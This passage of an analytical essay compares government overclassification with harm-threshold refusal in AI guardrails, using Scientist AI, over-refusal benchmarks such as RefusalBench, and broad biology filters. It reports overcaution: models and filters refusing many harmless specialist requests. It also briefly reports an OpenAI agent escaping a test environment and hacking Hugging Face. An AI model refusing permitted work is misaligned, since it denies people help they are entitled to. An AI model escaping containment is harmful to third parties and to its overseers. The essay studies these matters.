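The protection from punishment is probably the most interesting part because it directly addresses fear of blame. In the previous section's example, the official felt all of the harm from a release and had a threshold of 0.5 percent. If the new rule cut her share of the harm to 40 percent, her threshold would rise to 1.25 percent, and she would release the 150 items that ought to be public. But if it cut her share to 4 percent, her threshold would rise to 12.5 percent, and she would also release the 50 dangerous items. This is a good reason to limit the protection to unclear cases and honest judgments, as Goitein and Shapiro did.

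The audits look weaker. An auditor would schedule a follow-up if more than a quarter of a classifier's decisions were wrong. Suppose a classifier gets one document in ten wrong, near the top of the range that inspectors general have found. A random sample of 25 documents would lead to a follow-up only about one time in a hundred.

Ignoring the procedures could also trigger a follow-up, and Defense Department inspectors found at least one discrepancy in 70 percent of the documents they examined. The audits might therefore teach people to fill in forms correctly more than to classify less. They would also do little about secrets that meet the damage standard but do more harm than good, a problem Goitein and Shapiro deliberately left aside.

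Lin wanted to make classification cost something. Each classified word would have a price, depending on its level:

**cost = (price per Secret word × Secret words) + (price per Top Secret word × Top Secret words)**

Confidential words would have their own price, and unclassified words would be free. In Lin's example, a Secret word costs 5 and a Top Secret word costs 50, so a document with 4,000 unclassified words, 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words costs (450 × 5) + (200 × 50) = 12,250. Each office would get a yearly budget for classification and could keep some or all of what it did not spend. An office that ran out could move money from elsewhere, ask for more, or earn credit by declassifying old documents.

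This could also let people without clearances read more of a document. Every word in a paragraph counts at the paragraph's classification level, so a writer could save money by putting the one secret fact in a short paragraph of its own.

This scheme is weak because the price does not depend on whether the information needs to be secret. An office would save as much by leaving a spy's name unprotected as by releasing an equally long invitation to a family day. It could also cut the cost of a Top Secret paragraph by 90% if it marked the paragraph Secret instead. If an agency based its budgets on past spending, the offices that had overclassified the most would start with the most money.

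Goitein and Shapiro wanted one or two agencies to try their package for two or three years and ISOO to publish the results. No agency appears to have tried either their package or Lin's plan. A trial would have been fairly cheap and could have tested the incentive explanation itself.

Some agencies have adopted software that makes classifying easier. ISOO recommends tools that offer ready-made markings and sources, which should reduce clerical errors and may prevent some overclassification. But Goitein and Shapiro wanted the software to make people stop and think, and ready-made answers may make that less likely.

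### From 2022 to December 2026

The overhaul that National Security Council staff began in June 2022 had produced no new policy by the end of 2024. It may have done some harm. ISOO found that many agencies paused or slowed their work on separate rules for sensitive but unclassified information because they expected the overhaul to change those rules.

Congress did a little more. In December 2023 the president signed a defense bill containing much of the Sensible Classification Act (Senator Cornyn, *Cornyn, Warner Bill to Reform Security Classification System Signed Into Law*, 2023). According to Federal News Network, the bill that went to a vote required agencies to process requests for records more than 25 years old, unless the agency head explained to Congress why a record should stay secret. It also required training to hold employees accountable for overclassification, and gave the Public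 Interest Declassification Board more staff. Nobody seems to have measured the results, and the board was still asking for stable funding in May 2026.

In March 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to check whether their policies caused needless classification. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New executive order gives DOGE more control of agency records* pointed out that Obama's order already required much the same thing.

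The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reply shows how little such a review can achieve. David Wright (2025), the commission's chairman, recommended no changes, saying that all of its policies "specifically emphasize avoiding over-classification". The commission may well classify carefully, but its written policies are poor evidence of that, since Obama's order also emphasizes avoiding overclassification.

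Obama's order still governs classification in December 2026. The most promising recent change is modest. Blanton complained in 2016 that agencies seemed to learn nothing from the appeals panel's rulings. In August 2026, ISOO announced that the panel's staff would require agencies to confirm that they had added its rulings to their classification guides. If agencies comply, a ruling on one old document could prevent many needless new classifications.

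The panel will also vote on whether to send appeals back to the agencies that never answered them. This could shrink the backlog quickly, but returning a case to a slow agency doesn't release any documents.

### Machines that review old cables

Agencies are also turning to software because they have too much to read. The State Department reviews more than 100,000 old diplomatic cables a year and will have to review over 650,000 a year by 2030, according to the American Historical Association. The department began testing a machine-learning model for this work in late 2022.

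The department's staff trained the model on human reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about Confidential and Secret cables from 1995 and 1996. The model predicts what a reviewer would decide about each new cable and sorts the cables into three groups: those to declassify, those to keep classified, and those where the prediction is too uncertain, which a person needs to read. People also check a random sample from the first two groups.

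The State Department tested the model on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The model agreed with human reviewers about 96 percent of the time, an official told Government Executive (2023). FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* gives 97 to 99 percent for the same test, perhaps because officials calculated the rate differently.

The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. The department said this had cut the number people had to read by 80 percent and made decisions more consistent.

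Other agencies are following. The CIA demonstrated its own tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board in July 2025, and a research laboratory is testing models on real records. A Defense Department official told Federal News Network that recent models can use context, which a reviewer needs to tell whether "kiloton" refers to grain or to a nuclear explosion.

These systems could be very useful. Presidents postponed the deadline in the 1990s when agencies couldn't finish their reviews, and faster reviews make another delay less likely. But the systems act on secrets that are about 25 years old, so they do nothing about needless classification before then.

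The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. If reviewers had released 96 percent of the cables, a program that released everything would have agreed with them 96 percent of the time. And matching the reviewers' decisions is useful only to the extent that their judgment is good.

Blanton described an experienced reviewer who read two copies of the same White House email a little over a week apart. The reviewer blacked out the middle of the first copy and the top and bottom of the second. He later said the news had probably made different subjects seem sensitive each time.

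A model trained on thousands of past decisions can do better than a reviewer if the mistakes in those decisions are random, because many mistakes in opposite directions will cancel out and the model will learn what reviewers usually do. But if most reviewers are too cautious in the same way, the model will learn their caution too.

### How a model can copy past excess

Suppose an agency has 1,000 old documents like those in the previous section's example. It should withhold 50, but its reviewers withhold 200, including 150 that would do more good than harm if released. The agency trains a model on these decisions and tests it on another 1,000 documents with the same mix.

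Suppose the model's decisions differ from the reviewers' on 40 of the new documents. It withholds 20 that they would release. It also releases 20 that they would withhold, of which 15 should be public and 5 are dangerous.

| Who decides | Documents withheld | Withheld needlessly | Agreement with reviewers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 200 | 150 | 100% | 85% |
| Model trained on their decisions | 200 | 155 | 96% | 84% |
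| Perfect system | 50 | 0 | 85% | 100% |

The model agrees with 96 percent of the reviewers' past decisions but gets 160 documents wrong. In 135 of those errors, it repeats the reviewers' mistake of keeping a document secret needlessly. A perfect system would agree with only 85 percent of past decisions, so an agency that used agreement to choose between the two would pick the worse one.

Checking a random sample would not help much if the same reviewers did the checking, because they would object to only 20 of the 200 documents the model withheld. If the agency then retrained the model on their corrections, the model would copy their decisions even more closely.

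A model can also make this problem worse. Suppose reviewers needlessly withhold 60 percent of cables that mention a certain embassy, and nothing in the text predicts which ones. A model that must either withhold or release each cable will match the reviewers most often by withholding every such cable. If they withheld only 40 percent, it would match them most often by releasing every one. The State Department's third group is a sensible safeguard, because cables that divide reviewers should go to a person.

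In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Renato Rocha Souza and colleagues tried a similar method on the original decision to classify. They trained algorithms on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. The algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 percent of the unclassified ones. Classification therefore follows patterns that a machine can learn, but officials who consistently classify too much could also produce such patterns.

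The most useful part of the study may be the cables that the algorithms and the officials classified differently. Souza and colleagues found many examples of both overclassification and underclassification among them. An agency could send such cases to senior reviewers, but this would miss the 135 needless secrets in the example, because the model's labels for them match the reviewers'. To find those, the agency would need people to make fresh decisions about a random sample of documents, weighing the benefits of release as well as the harm.

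## What does this record predict for AI that refuses above a harm threshold?

The State Department's software copies what human reviewers decided about old cables. A machine could instead estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and refuse to give it if the estimate is too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues made one of the most detailed proposals of this kind in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain the world and predict events but not pursue goals. It could help human researchers, and it could also act as a guardrail, a separate check that blocks another AI system's risky answers or actions.

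Scientist AI is still mostly a research plan. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio helps lead, is working on it, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. If that works, one design could determine what several companies' systems refuse.

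### How an estimate becomes a refusal

In the 2025 version, the guardrail first identifies the plausible meanings of a safety rule, because a rule such as "do not help anyone cause serious injury" can mean several things. It then estimates the probability that an answer would break the rule under at least one of them, and rejects the answer if that probability is above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues also suggested rejecting questions with a wildly improbable premise, especially if harm could result, because the system's estimates are unreliable for such questions.

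*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the system's estimate to how much answering would raise the probability of harm. The system's designers name a harmful event, and the system compares the probability of that event if it answers with the probability if it doesn't.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. Before releasing that number, it estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing it would cause the harmful event. That risk is much too high for a deadly toxin, so the system returns only "noprediction".

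The 2026 paper measures the increase in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The system withholds an answer when:

**log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ threshold**

Suppose the threshold is a rise of 1 in the log-odds of the harmful event. If an answer would raise the event's probability from 1 percent to 30 percent, the log-odds rise by about 3.7, so the system refuses.

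This formula depends on the factor by which an answer multiplies the odds of harm, so the system can withhold an answer that adds little risk and release one that adds much more. An answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to ten in a million scores 2.3, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 10 percent to 15 percent scores less than 0.5, so the system releases it, although it adds more than five thousand times as much risk. The designers also set a floor below which the system treats all probabilities as equal. With a high enough floor, the system would release the first answer too, so the choice of floor could matter as much as the choice of threshold.

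### Comparison with the damage standard

Under a harm threshold, as under the damage standard for classifying information, the decision depends on the harm that release would do and not on the good. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the guardrail as comparing predictions with "predefined safety thresholds", which are set before the question arrives and so can't depend on the value of the answer.

The 2026 guardrail is stricter than the American secrecy rules in two ways. An official may leave a memo unclassified even if it meets the damage standard, but the guardrail withholds every answer above the threshold. Obama's order also tells officials to favor openness in doubtful cases, although they have often ignored it. The guardrail leans toward withholding an answer if one plausible reading of the harmful event makes it look dangerous, and a machine would apply that rule every time.

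In another way the guardrail is more sensible than classification, because it counts only the harm that an answer adds. A document can stay classified after it leaks, but the guardrail should allow an answer that anyone could find in a library, since withholding it would prevent very little harm.

Designers could also count some of the benefits by defining the harmful event broadly. Suppose they define it as any death at sea, whether from an attack or a storm. If the system estimated that telling fishing crews about the Navy's old radar would prevent more deaths than it caused, it would release the answer. But this method counts only benefits that consist of preventing the named harm, so it would leave out a scientific discovery or a better weather radar.

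Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and acknowledge that situations in which withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. The fishing crews are in such a situation, because withholding information puts them at risk every winter.

### Two questions with the same risk

Suppose a fishing association and a novelist each ask an AI system about a common type of coastal radar. The association wants to know how heavy the rain must be before the radar loses a small boat. The novelist, who needs one line for a thriller, wants to know how a small boat could approach a pier unseen.

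Suppose each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of helping an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, so its expected harm is 1 unit. The first answer would bring 6 units of benefit by keeping crews out of storms, and the second only 0.2.

| Threshold | Fishing association | Novelist | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for both | Answer (+5) | Answer (−0.8) | 4.2 |
| 0.05% for both | Refuse (0) | Refuse (0) | 0 |
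| A separate one for each | Answer (+5) | Refuse (0) | 5 |

The best threshold for each question is the benefit of answering divided by the harm, which is 0.6 percent for the fishing association and 0.02 percent for the novelist. Because the two questions carry equal risk, any single threshold produces the same decision for both, and that decision is wrong for one of them. Answering both is better here, but refusing both would be better if questions like the novelist's were more than about six times as common as questions like the association's. Over many questions, a system with one threshold will refuse some answers that would do more good than harm and give others that do more harm than good.

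The best defense of ignoring benefits is that people can lie about them. The novelist could claim to run a fishing fleet. Bengio and colleagues worried in 2025 that a highly capable AI might find a convoluted reading of a safety rule to satisfy a user's strong request, and a rule that counts benefits would give it more ways to do that. This is a serious objection to counting benefits when the possible harm is enormous. It is less persuasive for the radar, because the estimate of harm can already account for the chance that some people asking are lying.

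A system could also do something between answering and refusing. *SAGE* (2026), another guardrail design, has five possible responses: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points the user elsewhere, an internal review, and the start of a preauthorized incident procedure. A limited answer could warn the crews not to count on the radar in heavy rain without saying exactly how heavy. That would preserve most of the benefit. The novelist would probably get the same vague answer and be satisfied with it.

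### The most cautious plausible estimate

The way harm is estimated can also make refusal more likely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary committee of wise people with different theories of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the result may be too low when only the member who is right foresees harm. To be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk, the committee has to adopt its most worried member's estimate.

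Some theories are much less plausible than others, so Bengio and colleagues drop the least plausible and take the highest estimate among the rest. Suppose a system has four theories about what would happen if it answered the fishing association:

| Theory | Plausibility | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already know about the weakness | 60% | 0.1% |
| It would help an amateur slightly | 30% | 0.2% |
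| It would help a trained crew a lot | 8% | 3% |
| It would complete a plan already under way | 2% | 20% |

The average risk, weighted by plausibility, is 0.76 percent, so a system that used it would answer if the threshold were 1 percent. A system that dropped only the last theory would put the risk at 3 percent, and one that kept all four would put it at 20 percent, so both would refuse.

The system ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose share of the combined plausibility of itself and every theory ranked above it meets a cutoff. A cutoff of 5 percent would keep the first three here.

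The mathematical guarantee requires a much lower cutoff when there are many theories. The cutoff must be smaller than the chance of error the designers will accept, multiplied by the true theory's initial probability. Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. For a 95 percent guarantee of never underestimating the risk, the cutoff would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. Some very unlikely theories could then cause a refusal.

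The game was a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A player could pull up to 25 times, but a payout above a certain size made the machine explode and ended the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. With a very low cutoff, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With moderate cutoffs, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging.

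With high cutoffs, the method usually underestimated the danger of pulls that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, but still overestimated the risk of many safer pulls. So a method meant to err toward caution can make mistakes in both directions if designers loosen it to get more use out of it.

The trade-off may be less severe outside the game. In the game, large payouts caused the explosions, so reward necessarily brought danger. But Bengio and colleagues put overcautiousness first in their list of open problems, and suggested that a mentor could demonstrate safe actions to the system.

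Small risks also added up in the game. Even a guardrail given the true risks often failed with a threshold of 10 percent, because 25 pulls at that risk would have a 93 percent chance of causing an explosion. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues therefore added a second limit, on the total risk from everything the system releases.

A limit on total risk could make an AI system refuse more as its use grows. Suppose the designers accept a 1 percent chance of disaster overall and divide it equally among the answers. If the system gives a million answers, each can carry a risk of at most one in a hundred million, but that limit falls to one in ten billion if it gives a hundred million answers. The system might then refuse to give an answer that is as useful and as dangerous as before, because more people are asking questions.

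### Predictions from the secrecy record

Bengio and colleagues leave the designers to choose the threshold and the harmful event, and call the choice of event an "important and very difficult normative question". If LawZero supplies its guardrail to other companies, those companies will probably have a large say in the threshold, and they would then face much the same incentives as an official deciding whether to classify information.

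A California lawsuit has given AI companies a recent reason to fear blame for harm. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta called the company a "public nuisance" and asked a judge to order it to change its practices and give up profits from risky ones. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), and described it as one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same challenge.

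The suit shows that a company can be sued when its system does harm. An attorney general has much less reason to count the useful answers that the system refused to give. But the suit is about an agent's actions and OpenAI's safety promises, and the natural response is better containment and monitoring, so it doesn't show that OpenAI will refuse more questions.

If AI companies respond to blame as officials do, they are likely to lower their harm thresholds for refusal after a well-publicized harm and be slow to raise them again. Researchers could test this by putting the same borderline questions to versions of a model from before and after the incident. They should include questions on unrelated subjects, because an incident may reveal that some answers are more dangerous than people thought. The prediction fails if refusals of the unrelated questions don't rise, or if they rise and soon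 fall back.

Blame for withholding too much should also make people withhold less, as it seems to have done when officials began sharing more warnings after September 11. A scandal about a patient who died because an AI system refused to help a doctor should therefore lead companies to raise their refusal thresholds. If it didn't, blame would be a poor explanation of how companies set thresholds.

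The record also suggests that refusals will cluster in the parts of biology, chemistry and computer security that can help both attackers and defenders. Designers are likely to name harmful events in these fields, and companies would be blamed most for them. Even a perfect system would refuse more questions there, so the useful prediction is about over-refusal, the refusal of questions the system should have answered. A system that treated whole subjects as dangerous, as many officials did when classifying information, would refuse a larger share of harmless questions about viruses, for example, than about tax law. If the shares turned out to be similar, the prediction would be wrong.

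Specialists should lose the most, because their questions are detailed and often resemble an attacker's, and because most of the benefit of the answers goes to other people. A toxicologist's patients will never know that a system refused to explain how a poison works, so they can't complain to the company. A company could give verified specialists a less restricted version, but someone would have to guess in advance who needs it, as with need-to-know rules. Wartime patent secrecy seems to have held back mainly inventors without military research contracts. By analogy, a toxicologist at a small hospital should fare worse than one at a government laboratory.

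Researchers could test this prediction by collecting real questions from specialists and the public and having experts decide which ones deserved an answer. If the system needlessly refused the public's questions just as often as the specialists', that would count against the prediction. That could happen if refusals depended mostly on alarming words, because people outside a field may phrase harmless questions more alarmingly.

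Finally, the record predicts that refusals will spread to material that is already public, as withdrawals from the National Archives did. A company may have its own motive to refuse, because a newspaper can blame its AI for giving a criminal a recipe even if the recipe is also in a textbook.

The 2026 version of Scientist AI should resist this, since it counts only the harm that an answer adds. The 2025 version might not, because an answer can break a rule against describing toxins even if a library has the same description. Questions answered in standard textbooks would therefore be a good test. If a 2026-type guardrail refused many of them, then probably either its estimates were wrong or its owner had changed the rule. Each answer should be in a single textbook, because a system that gathers scattered facts may add some danger.

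### How machines differ from officials

An official who decides whether to classify a document also estimates the harm of releasing it, and fear of blame can affect both the estimate and the decision. Scientist AI, the system Bengio and colleagues propose, has no career to protect, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers, so it should have no incentive to exaggerate a risk. A company's fear of blame could affect only the threshold and the choice of harmful event, and outsiders could inspect both if the company published them.

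The system is also supposed to treat most of what people write as claims that may be false. It would therefore treat a Secret stamp as evidence that an official thought a document was dangerous, without assuming that the official was right. This might protect it from copying past overclassification, a risk for models trained on reviewers' decisions.

This is probably the biggest advantage of the design, but it doesn't change the company's incentives. The mathematical argument for the system's safety also doesn't justify any particular threshold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, which is the main reason to refuse questions about toxins or viruses.

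Refusals are also much easier to see than secrets, because a user who gets "noprediction" knows the system has withheld something. In the 2025 design, the same question always produces the same result. An auditor could run thousands of questions through the system at several thresholds and count how many refusals disappeared at each, but nobody can test officials' classification decisions in a similar way.

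But a count of refusals doesn't show how many were needless. To find that out, someone would still have to weigh the harm and benefit of each answer. Limited answers are also harder to notice than refusals, because if a system leaves out the most useful paragraph without saying so, the user may never find out.

Competition is probably the strongest reason to expect AI companies to do better than governments. Someone who can't get a document from the Navy has nowhere else to go, but someone whose chatbot refuses a reasonable request can switch to another. The company then loses a customer, so refusing hurts it more than it hurts an official. But competition can also lead companies to withhold too little. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that competitive pressure could make developers less cautious.

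Competition should reduce refusals less for specialists than for ordinary users. There are few toxicologists, and a company may decide that losing them as customers is cheaper than one lawsuit. They also couldn't switch to a less restrictive company if every company used the same guardrail or feared the same attorney general. So the secrecy record probably predicts more about how AI systems will handle narrow fields where a single harm would make headlines than about everyday questions, where it predicts little.

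A mistake in an AI system may also do more damage than one official's mistake, because it affects everyone who asks. A doctor who gets no help from one colleague can try another, but a system that always gives the same answer will refuse every doctor who asks the same question. Derivative classification spreads mistakes in a similar way, but a company can fix a bad software rule for all its users at once, while old copies of a secret memo may keep their markings for decades.

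The best argument for a very low threshold is that some harms are catastrophic. Suppose a typical biology answer does 1 unit of good and an engineered pandemic would do a billion units of harm. The system should then refuse whenever the chance that its answer leads to a pandemic is above one in a billion, and it might be right to refuse many questions from honest biologists. A company can also reverse a refusal later, but it can't take back an answer, just as the American government couldn't take back the captured Iraqi documents it had released.

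The best objection to a very low threshold is that nobody knows how to estimate a risk of one in a billion. If the system's estimates are often wrong by one in a million, it will refuse harmless questions almost at random, or refuse the whole subject. Some of those questions will come from people developing vaccines, whose work makes a pandemic less likely or less deadly, so refusing them could increase the risk the threshold is supposed to reduce. A very low threshold is therefore easier to defend for the few answers that would bring someone much closer to a weapon, such as a working recipe, than for everything else a biologist might ask.

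## Do AI systems refuse too much in practice?

Most AI systems now refuse few ordinary requests, but some refuse a large share of harmless requests from biologists. No company is known to use Scientist AI's guardrail yet, so the evidence comes from other designs. In some, the model learns during training when to refuse. In others, a separate filter blocks whatever it classifies as too dangerous, which is closer to a harm threshold.

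### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers collect harmless requests that look dangerous, put them to a model and count the refusals:

**over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests asked**

*XSTest* (2023) was the first test built to measure excessive refusal. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that a model should refuse. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *OR-Bench* (2024) used software to generate 80,000 prompts and found that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

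Someone still has to decide which prompts are harmless. *OR-Bench* repeats OpenAI's example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, a question a thief could also ask. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most disagreements about *XSTest* to prompts that are "safe but sensitive", such as some questions about privacy. Reviewers of classified documents also have difficulty deciding what is harmless.

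*OR-Bench* counts a refusal as needless when "a safe and plausible answer is possible". This leaves out refusals to give answers that carry some risk but would do more good than harm, like the one the fishing association wanted about the Navy's radar. The tests therefore measure something like overclassification in the first sense, where an official breaks the rules, and provide little evidence about the second.

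Researchers also disagree about what counts as a refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) counts a polite reply that steers the user elsewhere as a refusal, while other studies count such replies separately. Small differences in refusal rates between studies therefore mean little.

### Ordinary requests

Refusal rates on older tests have fallen sharply. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of *XSTest*'s safe prompts outright. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 0.4 to 2.8 percent for six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same models refused 15 to 45 percent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. Developers have had three years to train their models on questions like those in *XSTest*, so the fall probably exaggerates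 the improvement.

All of these prompts are unusual by design. The best recent figures for ordinary use come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test on 100,000 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Beam, which anyone can download, refused 2.3 percent of them. Two similar models refused 2.7 and 4.3 percent. Some of the requests were probably harmful, so the rates of needless refusal should be lower.

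Filters can add very little to these rates. In 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper about filters that check both the request and the answer. Anthropic wrote rules for what the filters should allow and forbid, and had an AI model generate training examples from them. An early version refused far too much. A later one raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A follow-up paper published in January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes a system that refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. It runs a check that uses little compute on everything, then a more careful check on whatever the first one flags.

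### What an average can hide

Suppose an AI system receives 100,000 harmless requests, and 1 percent of them come from toxicologists:

| Who asks | Requests | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

The company could truthfully report that its system refuses only 0.5 percent of harmless requests. But four-fifths of those refusals go to toxicologists, and the system is close to useless for much of their work. If the company stopped every needless refusal outside toxicology, the overall rate would fall only to 0.4 percent.

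An average limits the rate for any one group, which can be no higher than the average divided by the group's share of requests. For a field that sends 1 percent of requests, an average of 0.38 percent allows a rate of up to 38 percent. The newer filters' average of 0.05 percent allows at most 5 percent for that field, so they are less of a worry. But a field that sends only one request in 2,000 could still have every request refused at that average.

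When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they caught most requests about biology and chemistry.

### Protein design

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about specialists. In May 2026, the researchers asked 19 models for help with 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The harmless version involved an ordinary human protein. The borderline version involved a protein from a dangerous organism, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The "dual-use" version involved a protein from a tightly controlled organism or a toxin. They put each request to each model five times. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse.

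These are the refusal rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use | Plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
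| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 percent or less of the harmless requests. Grok 4.20 refused very few of them and still refused all 15 plainly harmful requests, so a model can refuse obvious misuse without turning away most biologists. Recognizing a harmful request disguised as ordinary research is much harder, and those 15 requests don't test that.

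Three models, including Mistral Large 3, each refused only one of 75 attempts at the plainly harmful requests. A company that looked only at over-refusal would rank these models among the best.

The figures for harmless requests may overstate how many refusals were needless. Weidener and colleagues classified requests as harmless by the protein named, and did not ask biologists to assess the risk of answering. Some methods for redesigning a harmless protein presumably also work on a dangerous one. Anthropic's models refused 10 percent of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 84 percent of those to design an enzyme, as we would expect if the filter responds to the technique as well as the target.

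On the other hand, some refusals in the dual-use column may be needless. One of those requests was for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step toward a treatment.

Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy 99.8 percent of the time. Weidener and colleagues thought this suggested a filter with a few standard replies rather than a model considering each case. They tested the service as customers receive it, so their results can't show how often the model would refuse without a filter.

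Hardly anyone has measured how much research these refusals delay. Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote that one provider's model would answer a routine request that another's flatly refused in the same week. They also cite an earlier test in which three of six models refused every protein-design task. Researchers increasingly have a model carry out a chain of steps, and one refusal can stop the chain. If each of four steps had an independent 10 percent chance of refusal, about a third of projects would stop before the end.

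### A deliberately broad filter

Anthropic admitted that Claude Fable 5's filter was too broad. When the filter detects a restricted request, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

Anthropic used a broad filter because it could not yet reliably separate good uses from bad ones. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and someone who wanted to cause harm might ask similar questions. Anthropic thought that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is fairly good even though the filter withholds too much from biologists, because a delay would have kept everyone from using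 the model.

Users noticed the filters at once. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an Interconnects newsletter post from launch week, called them "quite sensitive". In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the filter, and biology requests went to the weaker model about 85 percent less often. Most of the improvement was for everyday questions about health, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic wrote that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

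Anthropic also loosened its security filters. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, and users of Anthropic's coding tool should see about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a client's systems to find weaknesses, still go to a weaker model.

Counting every intervention as a refusal would exaggerate the harm, because a weaker answer is better than none. Anthropic also offers the Fable model with looser filters under the name Mythos, so its tests of the two give a rough idea of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives 75.3 and 74.6 percent for the November versions, a difference that could easily be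 chance. But these scores are averages over many kinds of task, so a virologist could lose far more.

The filters seem to cause more needless refusals than the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, though it gave bad answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1, with the full filters, still blocked some harmless security work because Anthropic had chosen "a wider safety margin" for a more capable model. A standard over-refusal test run on the model alone would miss those refusals.

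### Partial answers

OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. Its older models learned to judge whether a request was harmful, and then either complied or declined. In August 2025, with the release of GPT-5, OpenAI described a different method in a paper called *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. It trains the model on the safety of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the user, by scoring each answer in roughly this way:

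**score = helpfulness × safety**

Suppose someone asks about a poison. A full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its total is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a total of 0.1. An answer that covers symptoms and treatment but leaves out the recipe might score 0.6 and 1, for a total of 0.6, so training favors it. (These numbers are invented.)

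Unlike the damage standard, this method gives some weight to the benefit of an answer. But a completely unsafe answer scores zero however much good it would do, so benefit matters mainly in choosing among answers that are already fairly safe. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3, and found that the new method made answers to dual-use questions safer and more helpful, and the remaining mistakes less serious.

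Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to measure. If a model gives a vague reply to a question it used to refuse, its refusal rate falls, even if the reply is no use to a specialist. Half of the 18 leading models in *RefusalBench* often gave hedged, incomplete answers to dual-use requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced a test that counts partial refusals separately, but many published rates still come from tests that don't. Part of the fall in refusals since 2023 may therefore come from models giving partial answers instead of refusing outright.

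### Access for approved users

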